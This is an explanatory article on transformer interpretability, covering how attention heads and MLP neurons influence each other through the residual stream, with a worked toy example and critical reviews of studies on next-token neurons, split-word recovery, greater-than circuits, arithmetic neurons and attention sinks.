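# How attention and MLP sublayers interact in transformer language models

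## What do the attention and MLP sublayers each do, and how can one affect the other?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer, which some papers call the feed-forward layer, transforms each token's vector separately.

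The sublayers work on the same vectors in turn, so whatever one adds becomes part of the next one's input. For example, an attention sublayer might copy a name from the start of a sentence to its end, and an MLP might then respond to the name in its new place. This makes it hard to study either part alone, which is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced much of the vocabulary below in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, but they mostly studied small models without MLPs because they had had far less success in understanding MLPs. They acknowledged that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and that less than a third of the parameters can be understood without studying MLPs, since many attention heads interact with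 them.

### The layer equations and the residual stream

Write $x$ for the vector at one token position as it enters a layer. The layer computes

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x').$$

Although the notation doesn't show it, $\mathrm{Attn}$ at a given position also takes in the vectors at earlier positions, while $\mathrm{MLP}$ takes in only the vector $x'$. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025), a mathematical treatment of the architecture, likewise describes tokens as interacting in the attention layer but not in the MLP layer.

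Each sublayer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, and never overwrites it. The final vector for a token therefore equals its initial vector (its embedding) plus the outputs of every attention and MLP sublayer. The unembedding matrix converts that sum into one score, or logit, per possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this additive form as central because it lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from individual components.

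The vector is exactly the sum of these contributions, but their effects do not necessarily add up. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that difference.

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; sublayers read from it by multiplying it with a matrix and write to it by adding a vector. Multiplying the output weights of an early component by the input weights of a later one therefore gives "virtual weights", which describe how strongly the later component reads what the earlier one writes, even with many layers between them. An MLP typically has four times as many hidden units as the residual stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 hidden units have written to the stream for every dimension it has. Some overlap between what two sublayers write is then unavoidable, so overlap alone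 is weak evidence that they share a function.

Most models also normalise the vector to a standard size before each sublayer reads it, so the attention update becomes $x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where LN is layer normalisation, and the MLP update changes in the same way. Both Elhage and colleagues and Barez and colleagues leave LN out of their equations because, for any one input, it amounts to a fixed linear adjustment and a rescaling by a single number. That is reasonable, but the number depends on everything in the stream. Suppose a simplified normaliser divides a vector by its length, and a neuron reads the first coordinate of the result. If the vector is (3, 0), the neuron reads 1. If a head then adds (0, 4), the vector becomes (3, 4), its length is 5, and the neuron reads 0.6, although the head did not change the first coordinate. Sublayers can therefore influence one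 another weakly even when one writes in directions that the other's weights do not read.

### Attention heads

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs separately. From each token's vector a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them much smaller than the residual stream (often 64 or 128 numbers). To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. A softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights and projects the result back up to full size:

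$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x\right).$$

In the second formula, $x$ stands for the vectors at all positions together, and implementations also divide the scores by the square root of the key's dimension. Elhage and colleagues wrote the head in this form because it separates the head into two parts. The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from there and in what form it writes the copy. They justify the separation with a thought experiment. If we run an attention-only model once, save every head's attention pattern $A$, and run the model again with those patterns frozen, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens.

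These ideas are easier to follow in terms of features, which are directions in the vector space with a readable meaning. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, describes several known heads this way. A copying head's OV circuit turns the feature "this token is X" into "say X next". A previous-token head turns "this token is X" into "the token before this one was X", written one position later. An induction head, which continues "A B … A" with "B", has the OV circuit of a copying head. Its QK circuit matches a current token X with positions whose preceding token was X. Those positions have the feature "the token before this one was X" only because a head in an earlier layer wrote it there, so where the induction head attends depends on the earlier head's output. An MLP's output can also affect where a later head attends.

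### Neurons

An MLP has many hidden units, or neurons, and its output is a sum with one term for each:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\, v_i.$$

The vector $w_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, $b_i$ is its bias, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $v_i$ holds the output weights. The neuron takes the dot product of $w_i$ with the current vector and adds $b_i$ to get the pre-activation. It then applies $\sigma$ and adds $v_i$, scaled by the result, to the stream. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of the errors language models make with balanced parentheses, uses the same decomposition without the bias. In the original transformer, $\sigma$ was ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

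Newer designs are slightly more complicated. Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, applies a smooth activation function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. If one head supplies all of the first sum and another head all of the second, the neuron writes nothing unless both heads are active. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, in which a small router selects a few of many MLPs to run based on the vector, so an attention output can change which MLPs run.

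The usual summary, which Barez and colleagues repeat, is that attention routes and combines information across tokens while MLPs transform features and retrieve factual knowledge. The part about attention almost follows from the equations, but the part about MLPs is a contested empirical claim.

### Three routes of influence

A head's output can change a neuron's activation because the neuron's input weights multiply the whole residual vector. That vector is a sum, so the pre-activation splits into one term for the token's own embedding, one for each earlier head and one for each earlier MLP. Elhage and colleagues wrote this out for a one-layer model. If $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_I$ is the MLP's input weights, $W_I W_E$ gives the amount by which each possible token at the neuron's own position raises or lowers each neuron's pre-activation. If $W_V$ and $W_O$ are a head's value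 and output matrices, $W_I W_O W_V W_E$ gives the same for a token that the head attends to. They compare such a neuron, which has a separate set of weights for each head, to one in an image-recognition network, which has a separate set for each neighbouring position in the image.

A later attention head can also move an MLP's output to other positions. Suppose neuron $i$ fires at some token and writes $v_i$ there. A head in a later layer that attends to that token will add $W_O W_V v_i$, multiplied by the attention weight, at the position it is attending from. With the attention pattern held fixed, this added vector is linear in the neuron's activation. If the head gives the token no weight, it moves none of the neuron's output.

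Finally, an MLP's output can change where a later head attends. Output written at the position the head is updating changes the query, while output written at a position the head might copy from changes the key. Elhage and colleagues drew these distinctions for pairs of heads, calling them Q-, K- and V-composition (for query, key and value), and pointed out that V-composition differs from the other two. When one head copies what another has copied, the pair behaves like a single "virtual" head because the two moves combine into one. Q- and K-composition change the attention pattern, and their effects have no such simple description. Because the softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, an MLP that raises one token's score also reduces the weight on every other token.

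In a standard layer, attention runs before the MLP, which limits these routes. Attention in layer 5 can affect the MLP in layer 5 and everything after it, but the MLP in layer 5 can affect attention only from layer 6 onward. So only the head-to-neuron route operates within a single layer.

MLP neurons may also cancel part of the attention output. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. When such a neuron detects a direction in the residual stream, including one written by an attention head, it writes the negative of that direction. They took this as a hint of "memory management", in which a component clears space that others have filled.

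### A small forward pass

A small example shows why the effect of attention heads on MLP neurons is awkward to analyse. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and its vector at the current position is (1, 0, 0). Two heads write to this position: head 1 writes (0, 1, 0) and head 2 writes (0, 0, 1). The MLP has one ReLU neuron, with input weights (0, 1, 1), bias −1 and output weights (2, 0, 0). The example omits normalisation.

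With both heads active, the vector after attention is (1, 1, 1). The neuron's pre-activation is 0·1 + 1·1 + 1·1 − 1 = 1, which ReLU keeps at 1. The neuron then adds 1 × (2, 0, 0) to the vector, so the layer outputs (3, 1, 1). The other cases are as follows.

| Heads that write | Vector after attention | Pre-activation | Neuron output | Vector after MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
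| head 1 only | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | (1, 1, 0) |
| head 2 only | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 1) |
| both | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (3, 1, 1) |

The neuron fires only when both heads write. Each head adds exactly 1 to the pre-activation whether or not the other is there, so up to that point the contributions add. After the ReLU they no longer do. Starting from neither head, head 1 alone changes the first coordinate by 0, head 2 alone changes it by 0, and the two together change it by 2. Starting from both, the removal of either head costs 2, and the removal of both costs 2 as well, where a sum of the separate losses would predict 4. A researcher who removed the heads one at a time and added up the damage would count the same neuron twice. (The interaction term, which tests of causal coupling rely on, measures this discrepancy.)

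The heads' effects don't add here because of the neuron's bias. With a bias of 0, the neuron would output 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the four cases, and the effects would add perfectly. The effect doesn't depend on ReLU's sharp corner. GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, gives about −0.16 with neither head, 0 with one and 0.84 with both. Adding the two separate gains of 0.16 to the starting value predicts 0.16 for the pair, well below 0.84. Elhage and colleagues explain that they could multiply through attention layers once the attention patterns were frozen, but that the GeLU prevents them from doing the same through an MLP. This leaves the slower work of finding out what each neuron responds to and what its output does.

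Predicting real text requires conjunctions of this kind. In their one-layer attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues found that a head which raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head's output depends on the word it copies from ("keep"), so it can't favor "mind" specifically after "in". A neuron could in principle fix this by firing only when the current token is "in" and a head has copied in information about an earlier "keep", and then raising the score of "mind".

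In the same toy example, the MLP neuron can change both what a head in the next layer copies and where a head attends. If a head at a later position gives this token a weight of 0.5 and copies the first coordinate, it delivers 1.5 with the neuron on and 0.5 with the neuron silenced. The neuron can also affect a head at the current position that uses the vector there as its query and attends to two tokens, P with key (1, 0, 0) and Q with key (0, 1, 1). With the neuron on, the vector is (3, 1, 1), the scores are 3 for P and 2 for Q, and the softmax gives P about 73% of the attention. With the neuron silenced, the vector is (1, 1, 1), the scores are 1 and 2, and P gets about 27%.

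### Sequential and parallel blocks

All of this assumes that the MLP reads the vector after attention has written to it. Some model families are built otherwise. In a parallel block both sublayers read the same input:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x)).$$

GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model from 2021, and its successor GPT-NeoX-20B both use this parallel arrangement, so a layer's MLP does not receive that layer's attention output as input. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) give efficiency as the main reason in *GPT-NeoX-20B*. When a model is spread over many chips, the chips must exchange and sum their partial results for each addition to the residual stream. A parallel block needs one such exchange instead of the two in a sequential block. In an earlier codebase, the change increased training throughput by 15%, with similar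 loss curves early in training. GPT-J applies one shared normalisation to both sublayers. GPT-NeoX-20B has two separate ones because of a mistake that the team noticed too late to restart training, though small experiments afterwards found no difference in performance.

In a parallel block, the toy layer's neuron reads (1, 0, 0), so its pre-activation is −1 whatever the heads write, and the layer outputs (1, 1, 1). A neuron with the same weights in the next layer would read (1, 1, 1) and fire. So heads can still affect neurons, but only those in later layers. A chain of dependent steps can therefore be at most half as long as in a sequential model with the same number of layers.

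The distinction between parallel and sequential blocks matters in practice because Pythia, a suite of 16 open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, uses parallel blocks at every size. The suite was made for research on how models develop and includes 154 training snapshots of each model, which suits it to interpretability studies. Earlier reports had found that parallel blocks hurt models below about 6 billion parameters, but *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) reports that its models unexpectedly matched OPT models of equal size throughout. The two families also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the block type. At a given token in a Pythia model, the attention and MLP outputs of one layer may correlate because both depend on the same input, but not because one acts on the other. In GPT-2 or Llama, whose blocks are sequential, the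 correlation could also come from attention's effect on the MLP.

### Tools for taking the computation apart

Researchers test for such influences mostly by intervening on a model while it runs. In ablation, they replace a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs and measure what changes. Silencing the toy neuron was an ablation. Activation patching replaces a component's output with its value on a different prompt, so every later component receives the replacement. Path patching makes the same replacement only in the input to one later component, such as an MLP, which can isolate the effect along a single route.

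Elhage and colleagues combined these interventions in an early experiment to test whether chains of two heads mattered in their two-layer model. They ran the model repeatedly with all attention patterns frozen, first with head outputs set to zero and then with the outputs saved from the previous run. The differences in loss between runs isolate the contribution of chains of each length, and two-head chains contributed little in that model. They stress that this result covers only what heads copy from one another, because freezing the patterns removes any influence on where heads attend. Any later experiment that freezes the patterns also excludes an MLP's influence on where heads attend.

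Other tools analyze learned features instead of individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated concepts and so may have no coherent description. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct a model's activation vectors, such as an MLP's output, from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can stand in for the MLP. Barez and colleagues recommend transcoders for MLPs because an SAE trained on the output describes that output but not the nonlinear step that produced it. In the toy layer, an SAE on the MLP's output would find a feature in the direction (1, 0, 0). A transcoder could also show that this feature is active only when the second and third coordinates, which come from the two heads, are both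 present.

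## How does an attention head switch on an MLP neuron?

A head switches on a neuron by writing a vector that has a large positive dot product with the neuron's input weights. This was visible in the toy layer, which had two heads and one neuron, but it is much harder to see in a trained model. GPT-2 Large has 720 heads and about 184,000 neurons, and nobody knows what most of those neurons do.

### Neurons that predict one token

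Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, made the problem smaller by starting with neurons whose output is easy to interpret. They looked for "next-token neurons", whose output weights point toward the embedding of one particular token. To find them, they gave each neuron a congruence score, the largest dot product between its output weights $v_i$ and the embedding $e_t$ of any token $t$ in the vocabulary:

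$$s_i = \max_t \; v_i \cdot e_t.$$

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to unembed them, so a neuron with a high score directly raises the logit of its token when it fires. Most high-scoring neurons were in the later layers, and Neo and colleagues kept the 40 best from each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large.

They then ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a large public collection of text and code, and kept the 20 prompts that produced the highest peak activation for each neuron. They cut text from the start of each prompt while the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation, and dropped any prompt still longer than 100 tokens. For example, a news article about a new ballpark shrinks to "while baseball stadiums can come and", and the neuron for "go" fires on this text.

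To find the heads responsible, they computed a head attribution score for every head on every prompt:

$$A = h \cdot w.$$

Here $h$ is the vector that the head writes at the neuron's token, and $w$ is the neuron's input weights. Apart from normalisation, $A$ is the head's direct contribution to the neuron's pre-activation. Neo and colleagues called a head "active" on a prompt if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

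The clearest example is a GPT-2 neuron that predicts "as". One head was active when the neuron predicted the final word of "will be available as early as" and "would reach as high as", but inactive for "other kinds of work, such as" and "whatever he wants so long as". All four prompts strongly activate the neuron, so something other than this head must have switched it on in the last two. The neuron for "number" in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large has two such heads, one active for rankings ("peaked at number one") and the other for numbers that identify something ("passport number"). A neuron seems able to represent a word in general, while different heads detect different contexts in which that word comes next.

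### How strong is this evidence?

Neo and colleagues used GPT-4 to automate the search for such contexts. They took heads that were active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's prompts, gave GPT-4 the active and inactive prompts, and asked it to describe the difference. They then gave GPT-4 only this description and ten new top-activating prompts, and asked it to predict whether the head would be active on each.

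The explanation score is the average of GPT-4's accuracy on its "active" predictions and its accuracy on its "inactive" predictions. Suppose the head is active on six of the ten prompts, and GPT-4 predicts "active" for five, four of them correctly. Three of its five "inactive" predictions are then correct, so the score is the average of 0.8 and 0.6, or 0.7. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

The mean score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, not much better than chance, and it barely changed when GPT-4 saw 10 or 30 example prompts instead of 20 (0.571 and 0.565). But the scores leaned toward the high end, while those for random late-layer neurons leaned toward the low end, and the means in two smaller GPT-2 models and two Pythia models also beat the random baseline. These results support the claim that some heads respond to contexts GPT-4 can describe, but not that most do.

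The average score may understate how orderly the heads are, because GPT-4 missed a simple pattern. Some heads were active only when the prompt repeated an earlier phrase, as induction heads are, and GPT-4 described these prompts in vague terms such as "a more complex context". But a bad description can also score well. If GPT-4 gives the same answer for all ten prompts, the score is the share of prompts for which that answer is right, so a description that leads it to answer "active" every time scores 0.7 when the head is active on seven of the ten.

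Neo and colleagues also tested this causally by setting individual heads to zero in the three GPT-2 models and measuring how far the probability of the neuron's token fell. It fell more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it was inactive, with p-values from about $10^{-5}$ in the smallest model to $10^{-23}$ in the largest. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the drops were small relative to the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest that similar heads may be active in the same contexts, or that later heads may compensate for the missing one, which is known as self-repair.

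This check has a more basic problem. Zeroing a head changes the input to every later component, including the unembedding. A drop in the probability of "as" therefore shows that the head helps to predict "as", but not that it does so through the "as" neuron. Path patching from the head to the neuron would have tested this directly.

The attribution score treats each head separately, so it can't show whether a neuron needs several heads at once. In the toy layer, each head scores 1 even when it writes alone and the neuron doesn't activate. Another limit is that the two-standard-deviation threshold is relative. If the scores of GPT-2 Large's 720 heads followed a bell curve, about 16 heads would count as active on every prompt, even if the neuron's input came mostly from earlier MLPs.

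On any one prompt, normalisation mostly rescales all the heads' scores by the same factor, so leaving it out probably affects the ranking of heads less than it affects judgments about whether a head's contribution is large enough to switch the neuron on.

The result also covers only the top 20 of 10,000 prompts, the most extreme 0.2%, and the neuron may depend on other heads when it fires weakly. The 25–75% rule excludes any head that is active on all of a neuron's top prompts, even though such a head could matter most to the neuron.

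The formula also contains a mistake for Pythia. It counts heads in the neuron's own layer, which is correct for GPT-2 but not for Pythia, whose attention and MLP sublayers run in parallel. The effect is probably small, because the mistake concerns at most 12 of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M, and the heads that Neo and colleagues list as examples for that model appear to sit several layers below their neurons.

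### Words split across two tokens

Models often receive a word in pieces, which attention has to bring together before an MLP can respond to the whole word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used this process to separate the contributions of attention and the MLP, mainly in Llama 2-7B, which has sequential blocks.

In one experiment, researchers split words that the model normally receives as one token into two. To test whether the model recovered the word, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector at the second piece and the vector for the intact word at layer 30 of 32. The model recovered the word from some splits but not others. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model's next-word predictions stayed close to those for the intact word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model treated the "d" as the start of a new word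 and predicted continuations that would make "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones in two ways. Shared-last pairs have the same second piece, as in "po" + "or" (successful) and "err" + "or" (failed). The MLP at the second position receives the same local token in both runs, so any difference must come from what attention brings over from the first piece. Shared-first pairs have the same first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" (successful) and "fo" + "od" (failed). Attention can copy from the same first piece in both runs, so the difference should come mainly from how the model processes the second piece.

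For each pair, they copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the result moved toward the successful run's word. Before patching, the failed run's similarity to that word was about 0.43, and the successful run's was about 0.95. A patch that closed half the gap would raise the failed run's similarity to about 0.69. The largest effects were as follows, with layers counted from zero.

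| Pairs | Example | Patching attention | Patching the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared last piece | "poor" and "error" | 53% of the gap (layer 1) | 28% (layer 2) |
| Shared first piece | "folder" and "food" | 1% (layer 1) | 53% (layer 1) |

Attention can still be important in "folder" despite the 1%, because it writes nearly the same thing in "folder" and "food", so swapping its output changes almost nothing. Busigin and Pinter checked this similarity because a different second piece could have changed the query and so the attention pattern. The layer 1 attention outputs in shared-first pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, against 0.74 for words with different first pieces. Since the baseline is already 0.74, a high cosine similarity here is weak evidence on its own. The three heads that matter most separate the cases better, with similarities of 0.83 to 1.00 within pairs and 0.14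 to 0.23 otherwise.

The 53% for the MLP is harder to interpret because the second piece differs within these pairs. Some of the effect may come from information about "lder" alone, which the MLP could produce without using "fo". Patching in the MLP output from an unrelated word closed only 12% of the gap, but that word also had a different second piece, so this control doesn't settle the question. The shared-last pairs give better evidence that MLPs use information that attention brings in. The second piece is identical in those pairs, and patching an MLP's output still closed up to 28% of the gap.

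The attention signal comes mostly from three heads in layer 1. Patching one of them alone closed 17% of the gap, patching the other two together closed 7%, and patching all three closed 39%. As in the toy layer, the effects don't add, although normalisation or later layers could also cause this. Almost all of the effect came from the value vectors at the first piece, so it depended on what the heads copied and hardly at all on where they attended. Their output had a cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the intact word's embedding. The heads therefore deliver something about the first piece that the MLP can combine with the second, rather than a finished word.

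Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP does this by a continuous transformation, not by looking up a stored word. Their evidence is that when they scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal size, the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This evidence seems weak because they scaled the MLP's output and not its input. Adding a stored vector in gradually increasing amounts would also have a gradually increasing effect.

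The controls make the broader result more convincing. The same attention patch closed 51% of the gap for split words but only 6%, on the same measure, for ordinary pairs of words such as "the cat" and "a cat". It also raised the share of failed splits whose top prediction matched that of the intact word from 3.5% to 27.6%, while patching from an unrelated word gave 3.9%.

Attention acted first and the MLP second in all twelve models tested. Models with rotary position encoding, which lets heads use the distance between tokens directly, completed most of the process within one to five layers, while models with learned absolute positions took five to ten. Four of the twelve (GPT-J and three Pythia models) have parallel blocks, so the two steps have to happen in different layers. These results come from artificially split words and may not hold for rare words and names that are always split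 into several tokens.

### Comparing two years

In an earlier study, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced the route from heads to MLPs more directly. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. On average, it gives later years 81.7 percentage points more probability than the rest.

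Hanna and colleagues used path patching, taking the replacement values from a copy of each prompt with the start year changed to end in 01. If the patched route carries the year, the model's predictions should shift towards years that are too early. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one head in layer 9 had the largest direct effect on the prediction. But an MLP at the end of the sentence has no direct access to the start year, so heads have to bring it there.

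They found these heads by patching only the routes that pass through a given MLP. The MLP in layer 9 relied on the head in layer 9, and the MLP in layer 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8. These heads attend to the start year, and the vectors they write mostly raise the logit of that year. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 then raise the logits of all later years. The MLP in layer 8 affects the logits mainly through later MLPs. Patching its routes through them reduced performance by 39%, while patching its direct route to the logits reduced it by 14%.

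To test the whole account, Hanna and colleagues gave the normal prompt only to the routes in their circuit and the 01 prompt to everything else. The model kept 89.5% of its performance. When they did the reverse, it favoured years that were too early.

No single neuron in the layer 10 MLP computes "greater than", because a neuron always adds the same vector $v_i$, scaled by its activation. It can't raise the logits for years after 32 on one prompt and for years after 75 on another. The MLP instead combines neurons that respond to different start years. Summing the outputs of just the ten most important of its 3,072 neurons gives a rough version of "greater than".

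It is less clear what the MLPs use from the heads. The heads' outputs line up in order of year when projected onto two dimensions, which looks convenient for comparing numbers. But ablating these dimensions barely affected performance, and removing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs reduced the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

The interpretability company Goodfire revisited this circuit in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of one MLP and all later ones from sparse features. Several of the features it found promote large years, which broadly matches the earlier account. Others look less like a comparison. One was active only when the start year was 11 and promoted numbers close to 11, while another promoted even numbers after odd ones. Goodfire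 selected the features from a single prompt and examined them only at the last token, so the replication supports the earlier account of the MLPs but doesn't test its account of the heads. The differences from the earlier account may come from the transcoder rather than from GPT-2.

### Arithmetic in larger models

The same division of labour appears in models with six to eight billion parameters. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B add two numbers below 100, examining GPT-J in the most detail. They found that these models represent a number as a point on a curve that combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, the position on the circle of period 10 gives the last digit.

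In GPT-J, 20 of the 448 heads accounted for about 84% of what all heads contributed at the last token. Eleven of these, most of them in layers 9 to 14, mainly copy the two operands to that token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a representation of the sum, and later MLPs convert it into the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark went beyond a dot product between head and neuron by modelling each neuron's pre-activation as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b, where a and b are the operands. They did this for about 4,600 neurons, roughly 1% of the total, which were enough for the model to answer 80% of its prompts with all the other neurons replaced by their averages. Replacing the real pre-activations with these formulas preserved about 75% of the performance. The formulas depend mostly on a and b in layers 14 to 18, and mostly on a + b from layer 19. This is good evidence about what the neurons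 respond to, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that computes a + b from a and b.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) instead describes neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3-70B as a "bag of heuristics", each of which responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder. The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that detects a remainder after division by 10 also has a period of 10, but they differ on whether the neurons together carry out one algorithm.

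If a model always has the heuristic neurons, its failures may come from what switches them on. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama 3 models by giving them the same arithmetic problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. A shared set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

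The copied activations come from a run that had already solved the same problem, which makes the result less surprising. But it does suggest that the neurons were available in the failed run and received the wrong input. Naganna and colleagues did not trace the heads that supply this input. They cite Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), who found a small set of heads that carries operands to the last token for plain sums but fails for word problems and code. Different heads may therefore feed the same neurons in different problem formats, much as different heads fed the "number" neuron in GPT-2.

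### Gated neurons and groups of neurons

The head attribution score assumes that a neuron has one set of input weights. Gated neurons, such as those in Llama 3, have two, so a head can affect them in two ways. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) shows this for subject-verb agreement, the choice between forms such as "is" and "are", by taking the dot product of a layer 13 head's output with each set of weights of a layer 17 neuron. For singular subjects, the product with the gate weights is negative and the neuron stays off. For plural subjects, that product is positive and the product with the other weights is negative, so the neuron fires with a negative sign and subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. A score based on only one set of weights would be wrong about either when the neuron fires or its sign.

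Single neurons may still be a workable unit for this kind of tracing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Researchers could then look for the heads that feed those neurons without first training an SAE.

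Scoring neurons one at a time can still miss effects that depend on a group. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions, finds heads that attend to the instruction much more than the corresponding heads did before instruction training. It also links forming the response to sparse sets of neurons. Ablating a fairly small set of the earlier neurons made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. The effects of the later neurons were more additive. A head that supplies part of the input to many of the earlier neurons could therefore matter a lot, even if its score for each one is unremarkable.

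## How does an MLP change where attention looks?

An MLP changes where attention looks by adding vectors to the residual stream, because later heads compute their queries and keys from that stream. Suppose a neuron has output weights $v$ and fires with activation $a$ at position $i$. Leaving out normalisation, the score that a later head at position $i$ gives to position $j$ changes by

$$\Delta s_{ij} = a\,(W_Q v)\cdot k_j,$$

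where $k_j = W_K x_j$ is the key at $j$. If the neuron fires at position $j$ instead, the score changes by $a\,q_i \cdot (W_K v)$, where $q_i$ is the query at $i$. A change to the query affects where one position attends. A change to the key affects how much attention position $j$ receives from every later position.

The softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. A change to the query therefore multiplies the ratio of attention on $j$ to attention on another position $m$ by $\exp\left(a\,(W_Q v)\cdot(k_j - k_m)\right)$. In the toy layer, the neuron raised token P's score by 2 and left token Q's unchanged, so it multiplied the ratio of attention on P to attention on Q by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A method called QK attribution expands scores similarly, using features instead of neurons.

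### Neurons that switch heads off

Some neurons seem to switch a head off by changing its query. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing, but it can give most of its attention to a token from which it copies almost nothing. In GPT-2 this is often the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker at the start of the text. The BOS token can attend only to itself, so its vector at any given layer is the same for every prompt.

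*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found that, for the median head in a copy of GPT-2 Medium, the vector copied from BOS was 19.4 times shorter than the average vector copied from other tokens. Suppose a head copies a vector of length 1 from the other tokens and one of length 0.05 from BOS. If BOS gets half the attention, the head's output has a length of about 0.5. If BOS gets 95%, the length is at most about 0.1. When only the BOS score rises, the weights on all other tokens shrink by the same factor, so the head copies less from them but in the same proportions.

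To find neurons that control this, Gurnee and colleagues scored each pair of a neuron and a later head:

$$h_n = (W_Q v)\cdot k_{\mathrm{BOS}},$$

with $v$ rescaled to length 1. This is the formula for $\Delta s_{ij}$ with BOS as the target. A positive score suggests that the neuron raises the head's attention to BOS and so deactivates it, while a negative score suggests that the neuron activates the head.

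They then tested high-scoring pairs by path ablation. For the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 and one head in layer 5, they deleted the neuron's contribution to the head's input at the current token and left every other route intact. When the neuron was active, this reduced the head's attention to BOS and increased the norm of the head's output. Gurnee and colleagues show five more neurons that activate or deactivate heads in this way. They used only tokens in the second half of each text because heads have few other tokens to attend to near the start.

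The path ablation is better evidence for a route than the head ablations in Neo and colleagues' work on next-token neurons, because it isolates the connection between one neuron and one head. The weight-based score alone would be weaker evidence. It covers only the BOS key, but a neuron that raises the attention score of BOS by 1 and those of all other tokens by 2 would reduce attention to BOS. It also doesn't show how often the neuron fires. The path ablation addresses both problems for the pairs tested, but it measures the head's output and not the model's predictions, so it's unclear how much these neurons affect those predictions.

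### A large vector at the first token

Deactivation neurons depend on the first token having a key that heads can easily find. In many models an MLP makes this key. An attention sink is a token that takes a large share of attention regardless of its meaning, and it is usually the first token.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) traces the sink in Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers. It ranks the directions in the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding matrix responds to them and calls the weakest 5% "dark". A vector in these directions has almost no direct effect on the next-token scores. The MLP in layer 3 (counting from 0) writes a very large vector at the first token, almost entirely in dark directions. The vector remains through most of the model, and heads that need a sink attend to it. In the last few layers, MLPs and heads erase it and write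 a vector that predicts how a text is likely to begin.

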